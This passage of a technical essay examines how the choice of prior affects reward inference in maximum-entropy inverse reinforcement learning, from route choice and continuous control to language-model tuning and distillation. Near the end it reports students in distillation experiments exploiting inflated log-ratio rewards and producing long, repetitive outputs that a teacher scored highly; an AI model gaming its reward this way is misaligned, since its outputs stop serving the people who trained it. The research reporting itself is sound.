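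They tested the model with 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two good paths of equal length, one passing the obstacle on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group, 37 people, saw the same two paths plus two more of the same length that were similar to the right-hand one. A flat prior predicted that 23% of this group would choose the left path. LESS, which treated the three right-hand paths as one option, predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the flat-prior prediction but not from that of LESS.

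The three right-hand paths together attracted about as many people as 1.3 separate paths would have. An analyst who fitted a flat prior to the second group alone would conclude that the left path was 0.73 better than each of the others, although the first group slightly preferred the right. With only 37 people, the 95% interval for the 41% runs from roughly 25% to 57%, so the study is better evidence against the flat prior than for the exact form of LESS. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

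In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated demonstrations from each model and tried to recover the reward with both models. Each did better on its own demonstrations, so the advantage of LESS depends on people choosing the way it assumes. The simulations also showed that, with a flat prior, the analyst learns too little from a demonstration that has many similar alternatives, because they all take probability away from it, and too much from one that has few.

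The list also matters when there are too many paths to count, because analysts then usually sample some paths and treat the sample as the full list. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and repeated the inference with different samples. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the flat prior with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. They did not know the participants' true rewards, so these results do not show which method was more accurate.

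LESS also needs a list of features to measure similarity. Two streets with similar lengths and speed limits may seem quite different to a driver who cares about the view. If the options differ enough in ways the driver notices, the flat prior is close to right.

### Options the person never considered

The list can also contain options that the person didn't know about. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

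They simulated such errors on four grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list, and a robot inferred the reward from that path using a different list. They measured regret, the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's list. Negative regret means the wrong list helped.

| Where the best path appears | Robot's list compared with the person's | Mean regret |
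|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Shorter | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Longer | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| On the robot's list only | Longer | 0.23 |
| On the robot's list only | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, including one with a regret of 24.7, and its exact size is uncertain because each row has 24 cases. The mean is high because, when both paths on the person's list are bad, the person picks the slightly less bad one, which may be the worst path on the robot's list. In one case, the person wanted a short path with little lava, but the robot inferred a preference for long paths with a lot of lava.

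The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's list with the person's reverses the sign of the regret, provided the person would make the same choice from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero if each pair of lists is equally likely to occur either way round. Real mistakes may not balance like this. When the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

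They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since the worst errors occur when the list omits options that the person considered. A long list makes the robot less likely to infer the opposite of what the person wants. But it also adds more options that the person has never heard of and more near-copies of the same option, and both bias the recovered reward under a flat prior.

### Jaynes's case for equal weights

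One argument for starting with equal weights comes from Jaynes (1957), who in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* called the maximum-entropy estimate the least biased one possible on the given information, "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If nothing we know favours one option over another, unequal weights would express a preference we have no grounds for. Jaynes held that maximum-entropy estimates are the best we can make from the available information, whether or not they agree with experiment. His argument therefore defends them as a way of reasoning from limited information and doesn't show that they describe behaviour.

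The argument also depends on how the options are listed. If the options are "tea" and "coffee", indifference gives coffee a probability of 1/2, but if they are "tea", "coffee in a red cup" and "coffee in a blue cup", it gives coffee 2/3. An analyst who knows nothing about the customer has no more reason to choose one list than the other. In statistical mechanics, Jaynes's own subject, physics does much to determine which states a system can be in, but a road map depends partly on the mapmaker's choices. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) presents maximum entropy as only "one step" towards removing the arbitrariness in assigning priors.

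### The worst-case guarantee

A second defence avoids claims about indifference and treats forecasting as a game. The analyst announces probabilities q for the options, an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data, and the analyst's loss is the average of −log q(x), where x is the option that occurs. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that, under general conditions, forecasting the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case loss.

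The toll example shows why. The driver there pays 4/7 of a toll per trip on average, and the maximum-entropy forecast for no toll, one toll and two is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Because each toll halves the probability, it adds log 2 to the loss, and the average loss is

−log(4/7) + (4/7) log 2 ≈ 0.96

for *every* distribution with the right average number of tolls. The adversary can't increase it. Now suppose the analyst announces a different forecast. The adversary can choose 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 as the true distribution, and since a forecast that differs from the truth always has a higher average log loss than the truth itself, the analyst loses more than 0.96. No other forecast has as good a worst case.

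The version of the guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues proved for causal entropy also requires known transition probabilities. The guarantee is a good reason to use maximum entropy for tasks like predicting taxi routes. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether the principle is right. They caution that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

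The guarantee applies to a fixed list. With three drinks on the list and no data, the flat forecast has a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10 whatever the customer does. If the customer chooses tea half the time and ignores the colour of the cup, a forecast of 50% tea and 25% for each cup does better, with a loss of 1.04. But if the customer always takes the red cup, that forecast has a loss of 1.39. The flat forecast protects the analyst against customers who care about any distinction on the list, even one that hardly anyone cares about.

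It also doesn't show whether the fitted weights are the person's rewards. The loss depends only on the forecast and what the person does, so it is the same for a commuter who prefers the tunnel and one who takes it just as often out of habit.

The worst-case argument also does not favour the flat default over others. If we measure loss relative to some default p, as −log(q(x)/p(x)), the same proof shows that the best worst-case forecast is the distribution closest to p in KL divergence among those that fit the data. Grünwald and Dawid develop this generalisation for a wide range of losses. An analyst who builds the tunnel habit into the default therefore gets the same kind of worst-case guarantee as one who assumes no habit.

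## When a flat prior has no finite total

Equal weights on a finite list of options can always be turned into probabilities by dividing each weight by their total. If the list is infinite, the total is infinite and the division is impossible. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. The flat prior in maximum-entropy IRL can be improper when paths can be arbitrarily long or when an action can be any real number. A similar problem arises when the analyst divides time into ever shorter steps.

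### Paths of any length

Suppose a person in a room has four options at each step. Three keep the person in the room and one leads out. Every step has a reward of −1, with λ = 1 and no discounting. A visit of n steps consists of n − 1 stays and an exit, so there are 3ⁿ⁻¹ such visits, each with weight e⁻ⁿ. The partition function is

Z = Σ 3ⁿ⁻¹ e⁻ⁿ = (1/e) Σ (3/e)ⁿ⁻¹.

Since 3/e ≈ 1.10 is greater than 1, the sum is infinite and the path formula gives no probabilities. As in the grid of Mohammadpour and colleagues, the entropy bonus (here up to log 3 ≈ 1.10 per step) exceeds the loss of 1, so a maximum-entropy agent always does better by staying longer.

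Under a uniform prior each option has probability 1/4, so each extra stay multiplies the weight by 3/(4e) ≈ 0.28. The sum is about 0.127, and the agent leaves on 72% of steps. A prior that is a probability distribution always gives a finite Z when no reward is positive, because Z is then an average of numbers no larger than 1.

The two priors also lead to different inferences. If a person leaves on a share x of steps, the inferred cost per step is log(3/(1 − x)) with the flat prior and log(0.75/(1 − x)) with the uniform one:

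| Share of steps on which the person leaves | Cost per step, flat prior | Cost per step, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20 | −0.18 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 72% | 2.39 | 1.00 |

Someone who wanders at random leaves on 25% of steps. With the uniform prior, the analyst correctly infers that the wanderer is indifferent to the room, but with the flat prior the analyst infers a cost of 1.39 per step. The analyst would also infer that the person in the top row slightly enjoys the room under the uniform prior but dislikes it under the flat prior. Under the flat prior, the inferred cost is at least log 3 for anyone who ever leaves.

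Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that the partition function can fail to converge even when every reward is negative, but that it must converge for weights fitted to trips of finite length. An analyst therefore won't see the problem while fitting, but may when using the reward elsewhere. Suppose the room gains a fourth way to stay. With the wanderer's fitted cost of log 4, each extra stay multiplies the total weight by 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the sum diverges. The uniform prior correctly predicts that the wanderer now leaves on one step in five.

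Ziebart and colleagues also wrote that discounting guarantees convergence, which is true of the soft Bellman equations but not of the path formula with discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, the soft Bellman equations give the original room a value of about 1.69, which is positive although every reward is negative, and the agent leaves on only 7% of steps. In the path formula, the discounted rewards of any visit sum to at least −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10, so infinitely many visits each have a weight of at least e⁻¹⁰, and their total is infinite.

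Limiting the number of steps makes the sum finite, but the predictions then depend on the limit. At a cost of 1 per step, the average visit lasts about 90 steps if the limit is 100 and about 990 if it is 1,000.

### Speeds and travel times

A driver choosing a speed has infinitely many options, so π is a density (probability per unit of speed) and the sum in the softmax rule becomes an integral. A flat prior gives equal weight to equal intervals, so the analyst has to decide which quantity to divide into intervals.

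Suppose a driver on a 10-kilometre road is equally likely to choose any speed between 40 and 80 km/h. An analyst whose prior is flat over speed concludes that the driver is indifferent. Another analyst records the same trips as travel times, from 7.5 to 15 minutes. The speeds from 70 to 80 km/h cover only about 1.1 minutes of travel time, while those from 40 to 50 cover 3 minutes, so short times have a higher density. For a speed v on a road of length D, the density over time is

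q(t) = π(v) v²/D.

At λ = 1, the recovered rewards therefore differ by 2 log v plus a constant. Doubling the speed adds 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, so the second analyst concludes that the driver prefers 80 km/h to 40 km/h by 1.39.

Both ranges are finite here, so both priors are proper. The disagreement is the continuous version of the duplicate-options problem, since choosing a variable amounts to choosing how finely to list different speeds. That choice can also change which action looks best. If a driver's speeds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the recovered reward peaks at 60 km/h for the first analyst and at about 63 km/h for the second.

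Changing only the units has a smaller effect. Measuring speed in metres per second adds log 3.6 ≈ 1.28 to the reward of every decision, which matters only if trips differ in their number of decisions, as in the room.

Suppose an action can be any number and its reward always lies between −5 and 0. An agent that spreads its choices evenly over a range of width W scores at least −5 + log W, which grows without limit as W increases, so no policy is best. The integral of exp(r) is also infinite. It can be finite only if the reward falls without limit over most of the number line.

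A flat prior can therefore make ordinary variation look like a dislike of effort. Suppose a driver's small steering corrections follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 degree. With a flat prior, the recovered reward for a correction of a degrees is −a²/2 plus a constant, the quadratic effort penalty that engineers often assume. If bumps in the road alone produce these corrections, the default has the same distribution and the driver has no preference. If the default has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the reward is −0.375a², again plus a constant. If it has a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees, the reward is +0.28a² plus a constant, so the driver appears to like large corrections.

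### Putting limits on the actions

The simplest remedy is to limit the range of actions. In *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2025) assume that actions lie in a closed, bounded set and that rewards have an upper limit. The partition function is then finite for any fixed number of steps. The action limits become part of the prior, however. Doubling the range while keeping the prior flat adds log 2 to the soft value of each decision.

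Taking a limit also doesn't determine which variable the prior should be flat over. One of the policies that Sanokowski and colleagues use draws an unbounded number x and executes a = tanh(x), which always lies between −1 and 1. The density of a is the density of x divided by 1 − a², so using a prior that is flat over x instead of a adds log(1 − a²) to the recovered reward. If a runs from full braking at −1 to full throttle at 1, this term is 0 when coasting, −1.66 at 90% throttle and −3.9 at 99%. The same driver would therefore appear to dislike extremes much more under the prior that is flat over x. Their alternative policy draws x between 0 and 1 and executes a = 2x − 1, so switching between x and a changes the reward only by a constant.

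Computing entropy over the wrong variable can also disable the entropy bonus. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robots that choose rotations by drawing four numbers and rescaling them to length 1. Standard algorithms compute the entropy of the four numbers before the rescaling. If an agent shifts the average of one number far from zero, its rotations concentrate around a single one and its behavior becomes almost deterministic, but the entropy bonus stays the same. Measuring entropy on the sphere of rescaled numbers avoids this, because the uniform distribution over the sphere then has the highest entropy.

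### Jaynes's reference measure

Jaynes recognised in 1968 that maximum entropy is ambiguous for continuous quantities, because the answer changes with the choice of variable. To remedy this, he added a *reference measure* m, a function that gives each region's weight before any data are observed.

We can see where it comes from by replacing the continuous scale with n separate points and letting n grow. If the points have density m(a), each point near a gets a probability of π(a)/(n m(a)), and the entropy approaches

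log n − ∫ π(a) log(π(a)/m(a)) da.

The first term grows without limit but is the same for every policy. The second is minus the KL divergence from m, so maximum entropy on a continuous scale is KL control with m as the prior. Whether m is flat depends on the variable, since a measure that is flat over travel time has a density proportional to 1/v² over speed v.

Jaynes chose m with a symmetry rule that gives two problems with the same prior information the same prior probabilities. If we have no reason to prefer any unit of speed, changing the unit should leave the prior unchanged, so the prior must be proportional to 1/v. The same argument for travel time gives 1/t, which is the same measure, so the two analysts now agree. For the driver who is equally likely to choose any speed from 40 to 80 km/h, both infer a preference of 0.69 for 80 over 40, halfway between their earlier answers.

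The measure 1/v still has an infinite total over all positive speeds, so the analyst needs bounds on speed or a reward that falls off toward both zero and infinity. Like his argument for equal weights, the symmetry argument is based on what the analyst knows rather than how people behave. For example, a driver on a road with a 60 km/h limit may drive near the limit by default.

### Ever shorter time steps

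Many records are of continuous quantities, such as a boat's position or a steering wheel's angle. The analyst divides these quantities into steps of length h, and the prior determines whether the recovered reward converges as h shrinks.

Take a boat that the current and waves move at random. After a time h, its position along a line is normally distributed around some point c with variance σ²h. A skipper who adds a push of speed u moves the average to c + uh and leaves the variance unchanged. For a position at a distance d from c, the log-ratio of the two densities is

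[d² − (d − uh)²]/(2σ²h) = (2uhd − u²h²)/(2σ²h).

With the push, d is uh on average, so the KL divergence for one step is u²h/(2σ²). One second contains 1/h steps, so the divergence per second is u²/(2σ²), which is finite and doesn't depend on h. This is the quadratic penalty of KL control in continuous problems.

Entropy behaves quite differently. The table shows amounts per second for σ = 1, first for an even choice between two buttons at every step, then for the boat's next position, and finally for the KL divergence of a push with u = 1:

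| Step length h | Entropy of the button choices | Entropy of the boat's positions | KL divergence from drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.69 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 seconds | 6.9 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 seconds | 69 | −88 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 seconds | 693 | −2,035 | 0.5 |

The button entropy grows because the agent makes more choices per second. The position entropy becomes negative because each step covers a smaller distance, and a sufficiently concentrated density has negative entropy.

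The recovered rewards also diverge as the time step h shrinks. If an analyst assumes a flat prior over next positions and watches the boat drift with no current, the recovered reward for moving a distance d in one step is −d²/(2h) plus a constant. The apparent penalty for moving a given distance in one step therefore grows tenfold when the analyst samples the same record ten times as often. If the analyst instead uses the drift as the prior, the recovered reward is zero at every sampling rate.

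Todorov derived the corresponding limit of the linear Bellman equation. Setting h to 0 directly gives only z = z. But if each step has a reward of h r(x), rearranging the equation and dividing by h before taking the limit gives, at λ = 1,

−r(x) z(x) = L[z](x),

where L[z] is the average rate at which the desirability z changes as the boat drifts from x. The derivation assumes that the values for finite h converge fast enough. The best push is σ² times the slope of V = log z.

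An analyst can use these formulas in reverse to recover a reward from observed motion. Suppose σ = 1 and a skipper in still water always pushes towards a buoy at x = 0 with velocity u = −x. Then V has slope −x, and V and the recovered reward are each −x²/2 plus a constant, so the skipper wants to be near the buoy. If the current itself carries boats towards the buoy at velocity −x, a skipper whose boat moves the same way is not pushing, and the recovered reward is constant.

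In practice, Dvijotham and Todorov preferred not to make h too small, because they found that larger steps usually worked better for a given number of samples. They used h = 0.1 for their pendulum.

The limit is finite only if the skipper leaves the size of the random movements unchanged. If the skipper damps them by 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.010 per step, however short the step. That is about 1 per second at h = 0.01 and 10 per second at h = 0.001, and it grows without limit as h shrinks. In this limit, the model gives an infinite penalty to steadying a boat or a shaking hand.

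### Entropy bonuses in continuous time

Machine-learning researchers usually keep the entropy bonus and change how it scales. Suppose one button yields 1 more unit of reward per second than another, and the agent chooses again every h seconds with λ = 1. The better button yields h more per choice, so the softmax rule picks it 73% of the time at h = 1 but 52.5% at h = 0.1, and the choices approach an even split as h shrinks to zero. An analyst who sees the better button chosen 73% of the time would therefore infer a difference of 10 per second if the agent chooses ten times a second, and 100 per second if it chooses a hundred times a second.

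In *Discretization error from regularized Reinforcement Learning to continuous-time stochastic control*, Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026) multiply the entropy bonus by h as well. The effective temperature for one step is λh, so the softmax rule gives 73% at every step length and the recovered reward per second no longer depends on h. If the action is continuous, however, the recovered reward still contains λ log π(a|s), so it depends on which variable is used to describe the action.

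Pham and colleagues bound how much an agent loses by applying the best policy of the step-by-step problem to the continuous one. They assume a bounded set of actions and random movements that the agent can't change. Up to constants and logarithms, their upper bound is λ + h/λᴺ, where N is the number of dimensions of the action. The first term comes from the entropy bonus and the second from the steps. With the best choice of λ, the bound shrinks like h^(1/(N + 1)). For h = 0.01, this expression is 0.1 for one-dimensional actions but about 0.5 for six-dimensional ones, such as those of a robot arm with six joints. They note that a different method without an entropy bonus achieves an error proportional to h.

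Shorter steps also make the agent's randomness harder to detect from the movement alone. Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Jia, Ouyang and Zhang that, as the steps shrink, the system moves as if the agent always applied its average action. For example, suppose a skipper chooses at random every h seconds between pushing forwards and backwards at speed 1. After one second, the boat's average displacement is zero, with a standard deviation of √h, which is 0.32 at h = 0.1 and 0.03 at h = 0.001. At small h, the boat moves almost as if the skipper never pushed, even though the random choices have the highest possible entropy and never pushing has none. An analyst who needs log π therefore has to record the actions.

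An alternative is to count choices only when they happen. *Action-Driven Processes for Continuous-Time Control* (2025) models actions as events that arrive after random waits, and shows that the KL divergence between two such processes gives the standard maximum-entropy objective. With an average of ρ events per second, the entropy bonus per second is ρ times the entropy of one choice, which is finite. This suits a driver who makes decisions at junctions. A skipper steers continuously, so the analyst would have to choose ρ, and doubling it would double the bonus.

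The forward problem in continuous time is now fairly well understood. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the gap to the best policy shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λτ), where τ is learning time. The gap includes a KL divergence between the best policy and the current one, which has to be finite for the bound to be useful. These results show that an agent with a suitably scaled entropy bonus can learn from a given reward, but not which variable a demonstrator's choices are flat in.

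### A default for whole paths

The KL formula for paths can avoid densities over particular variables altogether. Wang and colleagues write it as a ratio. Let P be the distribution of a person's paths when no reward influences them, and Q the distribution of their actual paths. In the notation used here,

dQ/dP(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)/λ) / E_P[exp(R/λ)],

where E_P is the average over default paths. The left side, which mathematicians call a Radon–Nikodym derivative, is how many times more likely Q makes a path than P does. Since it compares two probabilities of the same event, it is the same whether we describe the path by speeds or by travel times.

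The drawback is that the analyst has to specify P, and no uniform probability distribution over all continuous paths exists. Wang and colleagues also consider the KL divergence unreliable for online behaviour, where the observed paths and the model's paths may not overlap. They propose replacing it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. That distance stays finite for the skipper who steadies the boat. But it depends on how the distance between two paths is measured, and speeds and travel times give different distances, so the choice of variable matters again.

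### What survives a change of variable

Some conclusions from a flat prior are the same whichever variable the prior is flat in. Suppose our driver is equally likely to choose any speed from 40 to 80 km/h when the road is dry, while in rain the density at 80 is a quarter of that at 40. The analyst who uses speed infers that the driver is indifferent between 80 and 40 on dry days and prefers 40 by 1.39 in rain. The analyst who uses travel time infers that the driver prefers 80 by 1.39 on dry days and is indifferent in rain. Both find that rain moves the preference by 1.39 towards 40, because the term 2 log v is the same in both kinds of weather and cancels.

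| Feature of the recovered reward | New units (km/h to m/s) | New variable (speed to travel time) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two speeds on the same day | Same | Changes |
| Best speed | Same | Changes |
| Reward per decision | Changes | Changes |
| Effect of rain on the difference between two speeds | Same | Same |
| Log-ratio to a specified default | Same | Same |

In the last row, the analyst also converts the default to the new variable. Both densities are then multiplied by the same factor, v²/D for travel time, which cancels in the ratio.

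## Methods that replace the flat prior with a measured one

A log-ratio to a specified default does not depend on the choice of variables, but the analyst needs a source for the default. Researchers have used the laws of motion, a baseline policy, an agent's behaviour on other tasks and a language model before its final training. In each case, the recovered reward describes departures from that default.

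### The motion of a body left alone

The prior for a machine or a limb comes from physics. Dvijotham and Todorov objected to uniform dynamics in physical systems and derived the prior for their pendulum from its equations of motion. As with the drifting boat, the next state after a short time h follows a normal distribution, centred on the state to which gravity and the other passive forces would carry the pendulum.

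Suppose someone holds a weight still. With h = 0.1 seconds and σ = 1, as in the pendulum experiments, gravity alone would add about 1 metre per second to the weight's downward speed at each step, with a variance of 0.1, but the holder's push keeps the average change at 0. With a flat prior, the log density of no change exceeds that of a 1 metre per second change by 1²/(2 × 0.1) = 5, so we infer that stillness is worth 5 more than falling. With gravity in the prior, the difference is 10, because the prior's own log density is 5 higher for falling than for stillness. If the person lets go, we infer a preference of 5 for falling under the flat prior and no preference under the physical one.

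Separating gravity from the reward also makes the reward easier to reuse. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that one can reuse a learned reward under different dynamics, which is difficult with a value function. To predict how the same person would hold the weight on the Moon, an analyst can keep the reward, replace the prior and recompute the value function.

In a grid world, the demonstrator chooses from a list of actions, and the state changes only when the demonstrator acts. Dvijotham and Todorov compute the passive dynamics for this case from the cost of each action, which the analyst must know in advance. If actions are deterministic, an action that costs 1 more than another has e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times the other's default probability. Equal costs give the uniform prior used in their grid-world tests. The method therefore replaces an assumption about default probabilities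 with one about action costs.

The analyst must also know the size of the disturbances. The penalty for a push is inversely proportional to σ², so an analyst who takes σ to be twice its real size underestimates the penalty by a factor of four. The equations of motion also leave out learned habits, so a person who always lifts with the left hand out of habit departs from the passive dynamics in the same way as one who prefers the left hand.

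### A baseline policy and sampled paths

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the analyst supply any baseline policy as the prior. Let Q(ζ) be the probability of path ζ when an agent follows the baseline in the real environment. Their method picks the distribution P over paths of a fixed length that minimises KL(P‖Q), while keeping each expected feature count within a tolerance ε of the demonstrator's. The solution is

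P(ζ) = Q(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z,

which is the path formula of KL control at λ = 1. The weights θ describe how the demonstrator differs from the baseline. In the toll example, a flat prior gave each toll a weight of −0.69. If the baseline already takes the free, one-toll and two-toll routes on 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of trips, it pays as many tolls as the driver does, and the weight is 0.

The tolerance ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations. It adds a term −ε|θ| to the likelihood for each feature, which pulls the weights towards zero and the model towards the baseline. With 70 trips and a baseline that gives the three routes equal probability, the formula at 95% confidence gives ε ≈ 0.29, and the weight on tolls shrinks from −0.69 to −0.21. The choice of baseline therefore matters more when there are fewer demonstrations.

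Fitting the weights requires the expected feature counts under P, which normally means having a model of the environment. Boularias and colleagues estimate them from trial runs instead. An agent follows some sampling policy, and each path it produces gets the weight

(U(ζ)/S(ζ)) exp(θ · f(ζ)),

where U(ζ) and S(ζ) are the products of the action probabilities along the path under the baseline and the sampling policy. A path that the sampling policy takes twice as often as the baseline counts half as much. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The weighted average of the features then estimates the expected counts. This becomes unreliable for long paths. If the two policies differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 50 steps, the ratio reaches 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, and a few paths can dominate the average.

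The experiments used a simulated racetrack, a grid and a children's toy. On the racetrack, with 5,100 states and 10 demonstrations, the new method recovered a reward close to the expert's, and so did maximum-entropy IRL with a model of the transitions learned from samples. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves succeeded 70% of the time, the learned model was too inaccurate, and maximum-entropy IRL failed to recover the reward at the goal. The new method found a reward similar to the expert's from only 10 sampled paths.

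The toy was a ball on a string that the player swings into a cup. The researchers recorded people's movements, gave the method 10 successful ones and described them with 290 features. A search guided by the learned reward caught the ball every time after 1,000 sampled paths, averaged over three runs. The search started from other recorded human movements, altered just enough to miss the cup, which made the task easier.

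These results are stronger evidence for sampling than for a better prior. None of the tests compares different baselines, and the racetrack and grid tests sampled their paths from a uniform policy. The formula also reweights whole paths, including any luck in them, so it keeps the optimism about chance outcomes that distorted the airport example.

### Defaults learned from other tasks

When an agent has many goals, some of its behaviour is the same whatever the goal, and this shared behaviour can serve as the default. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) trains a default policy alongside the agent. The agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the default, while the default learns to predict the agent's actions.

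The default policy must receive less information than the agent. With the same information it could copy the agent exactly, so every log-ratio would be zero and an analyst who used it as a prior would recover no reward. Without the goal, the default can at best learn the agent's average behaviour over all goals. For a simulated four-legged walker that has to reach a series of targets, the default receives the joint angles but not the targets, so it learns to walk. The KL divergence stays low while the walker travels between targets and rises sharply near each one, where the walker has to stop and turn.

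Galashov and colleagues write that the default "effectively acts like a shaping reward" while the agent learns. By the exchange rule, the default adds λ log p(a|s) to the reward. Unlike shaping in the sense of Ng and colleagues, this term differs between actions in the same state and can change which policy is best.

Learned defaults sped up training considerably when the agent had a complex body, such as a humanoid with 21 motors, and was rewarded only for reaching a goal. They had little or no effect with a simple jumping ball or with a reward that guided every step. In a set of 30 three-dimensional games with 648 possible actions, an agent with a uniform default did worse than agents with learned ones. Even a default that ignored everything the agent saw and did helped, because it learned to move forward 70% of the time and backward 10%. The advantage disappeared when the agents used a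 shorter, hand-picked list of actions, which already worked as a prior because it contained more forward moves than backward ones.

Here the researchers knew the reward and wanted faster learning. An analyst could apply the same idea to a person's trips. Suppose half of a commuter's trips are to work and half are to the shops, and the commuter takes the bridge rather than the tunnel on 23% of the work trips and 5% of the shopping trips. The default is the average, 14%. Relative to that default, the work trips show a preference of 0.6 for the bridge, whereas a flat prior gives a preference of 1.2 for the tunnel. But the 0.6 means only that the bridge suits work trips better than it suits the average trip. If the commuter fears heights on every trip, the fear lowers the bridge's default share too, so it doesn't appear in the recovered reward.

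### Language models before and after tuning

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then tune it, often by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from the model they started with. That starting model is the prior, and anyone with access to it can compute the probability it gives to any text.

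If we treat a whole response y to a prompt x as a single action, nothing follows it, and the inversion formula becomes

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) + V(x),

where π is the tuned model and p the starting model. V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratio gives the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt. For example, suppose the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and the tuned model gives each half the time. At λ = 1, tuning has rewarded A by log(0.5/0.2) − log(0.5/0.8) ≈ 1.39 more than B. With a flat prior, the two answers look equally good.

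Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this identity in 2023 for *direct preference optimisation*, which tunes a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They took a model that predicts those choices from the reward and replaced the reward with the log-ratio. V(x) cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt, so developers can tune the language model without first training a separate reward model.

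Others use the identity in reverse, to infer a reward from an already tuned model. The identity holds exactly only if tuning reached the optimum of a KL-penalised objective. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat their tuned model as optimal in this sense. They also note that λ cannot be recovered from the models before and after tuning, so the scale of the reward stays unknown.

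### Log-ratios as rewards for another model

Much of the recent work concerns *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own responses and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token. The student learns to reduce its KL divergence from the teacher. Writing T for the teacher's probabilities and π for the student's,

−KL(π‖T) = E[log T] + H(π).

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that the student is a maximum-entropy agent whose reward is log T. An analyst with a flat prior would recover the same reward from the teacher's behaviour.

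Adding and subtracting the log-probability of a reference model p rewrites the objective as E[log(T/p)] − KL(π‖p). Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning beyond Teacher* that any reference works, because it cancels. The reference only has to give every token nonzero probability, as *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) spells out. This is the exchange rule again, so a student that only has to copy the teacher doesn't need a measured prior.

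The reference starts to matter when the reward has a different weight from the penalty. Multiplying the reward by k gives

π ∝ p (T/p)ᵏ.

In the example with two answers and k = 1.25, the student gives answer A 59% of the time if the reference is the model before tuning, so it moves further in the direction of the tuning. With a uniform reference, it stays at 50%.

Yang and colleagues tried this with a model of 4 billion parameters and teachers they had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The student's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 15.4% to 46.5% with ordinary distillation and to 48.0% with k = 1.25, compared with 46.0% for the teacher. At k = 1.5, performance could become unstable and fall, which they attribute to the student exploiting tokens with excessively large log-ratios. When they distilled a larger teacher into a smaller student, the teacher's own starting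 model worked better as the reference than the student's, because the log-ratio between a large model and a small one also includes their other differences.

The choice of prior matters even more in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. They trained other models on the log-ratio between the probabilities a 1.5-billion-parameter model assigned after reinforcement learning and those it assigned before. Reinforcement learning had raised the small model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, from 28.5% to 51.3%. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% before this training. Ordinary distillation from the small tuned model lowered the student's score to about 50%, because the student also copied the small model's limitations. Training on the log-ratio instead, with a penalty for departing from the student's own starting point, raised the score to 63.1%.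 Another student, Qwen3-1.7B, went from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight GPUs.

The log-ratio is unreliable for text that neither of the two small models would normally write, because it then compares two very small probabilities. In one test, training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved the student closer to the tuned model than training on 2,000 tokens did, but accuracy was lower (45.6% against 48.8%). The suspected cause is misleading rewards on late passages, where the text is least like what the small models normally write. The best penalty strength also differed from one pair of models to another.

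Ordinary distillation, with log T as the reward, has a worse failure. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Afterwards, 99.4% of the student's responses on AIME problems ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's responses reached the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive, yet it had scored the student's long, repetitive responses highly. This is likely because repetitive text is easy to predict, so each further token gets a high probability. Each token's reward depends only on that token and the text before it, so the reward does not discourage the student from starting to repeat itself. A different reference would not have helped, because the reference cancels at equal weights. Excluding responses that reached the limit from training raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage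 points.

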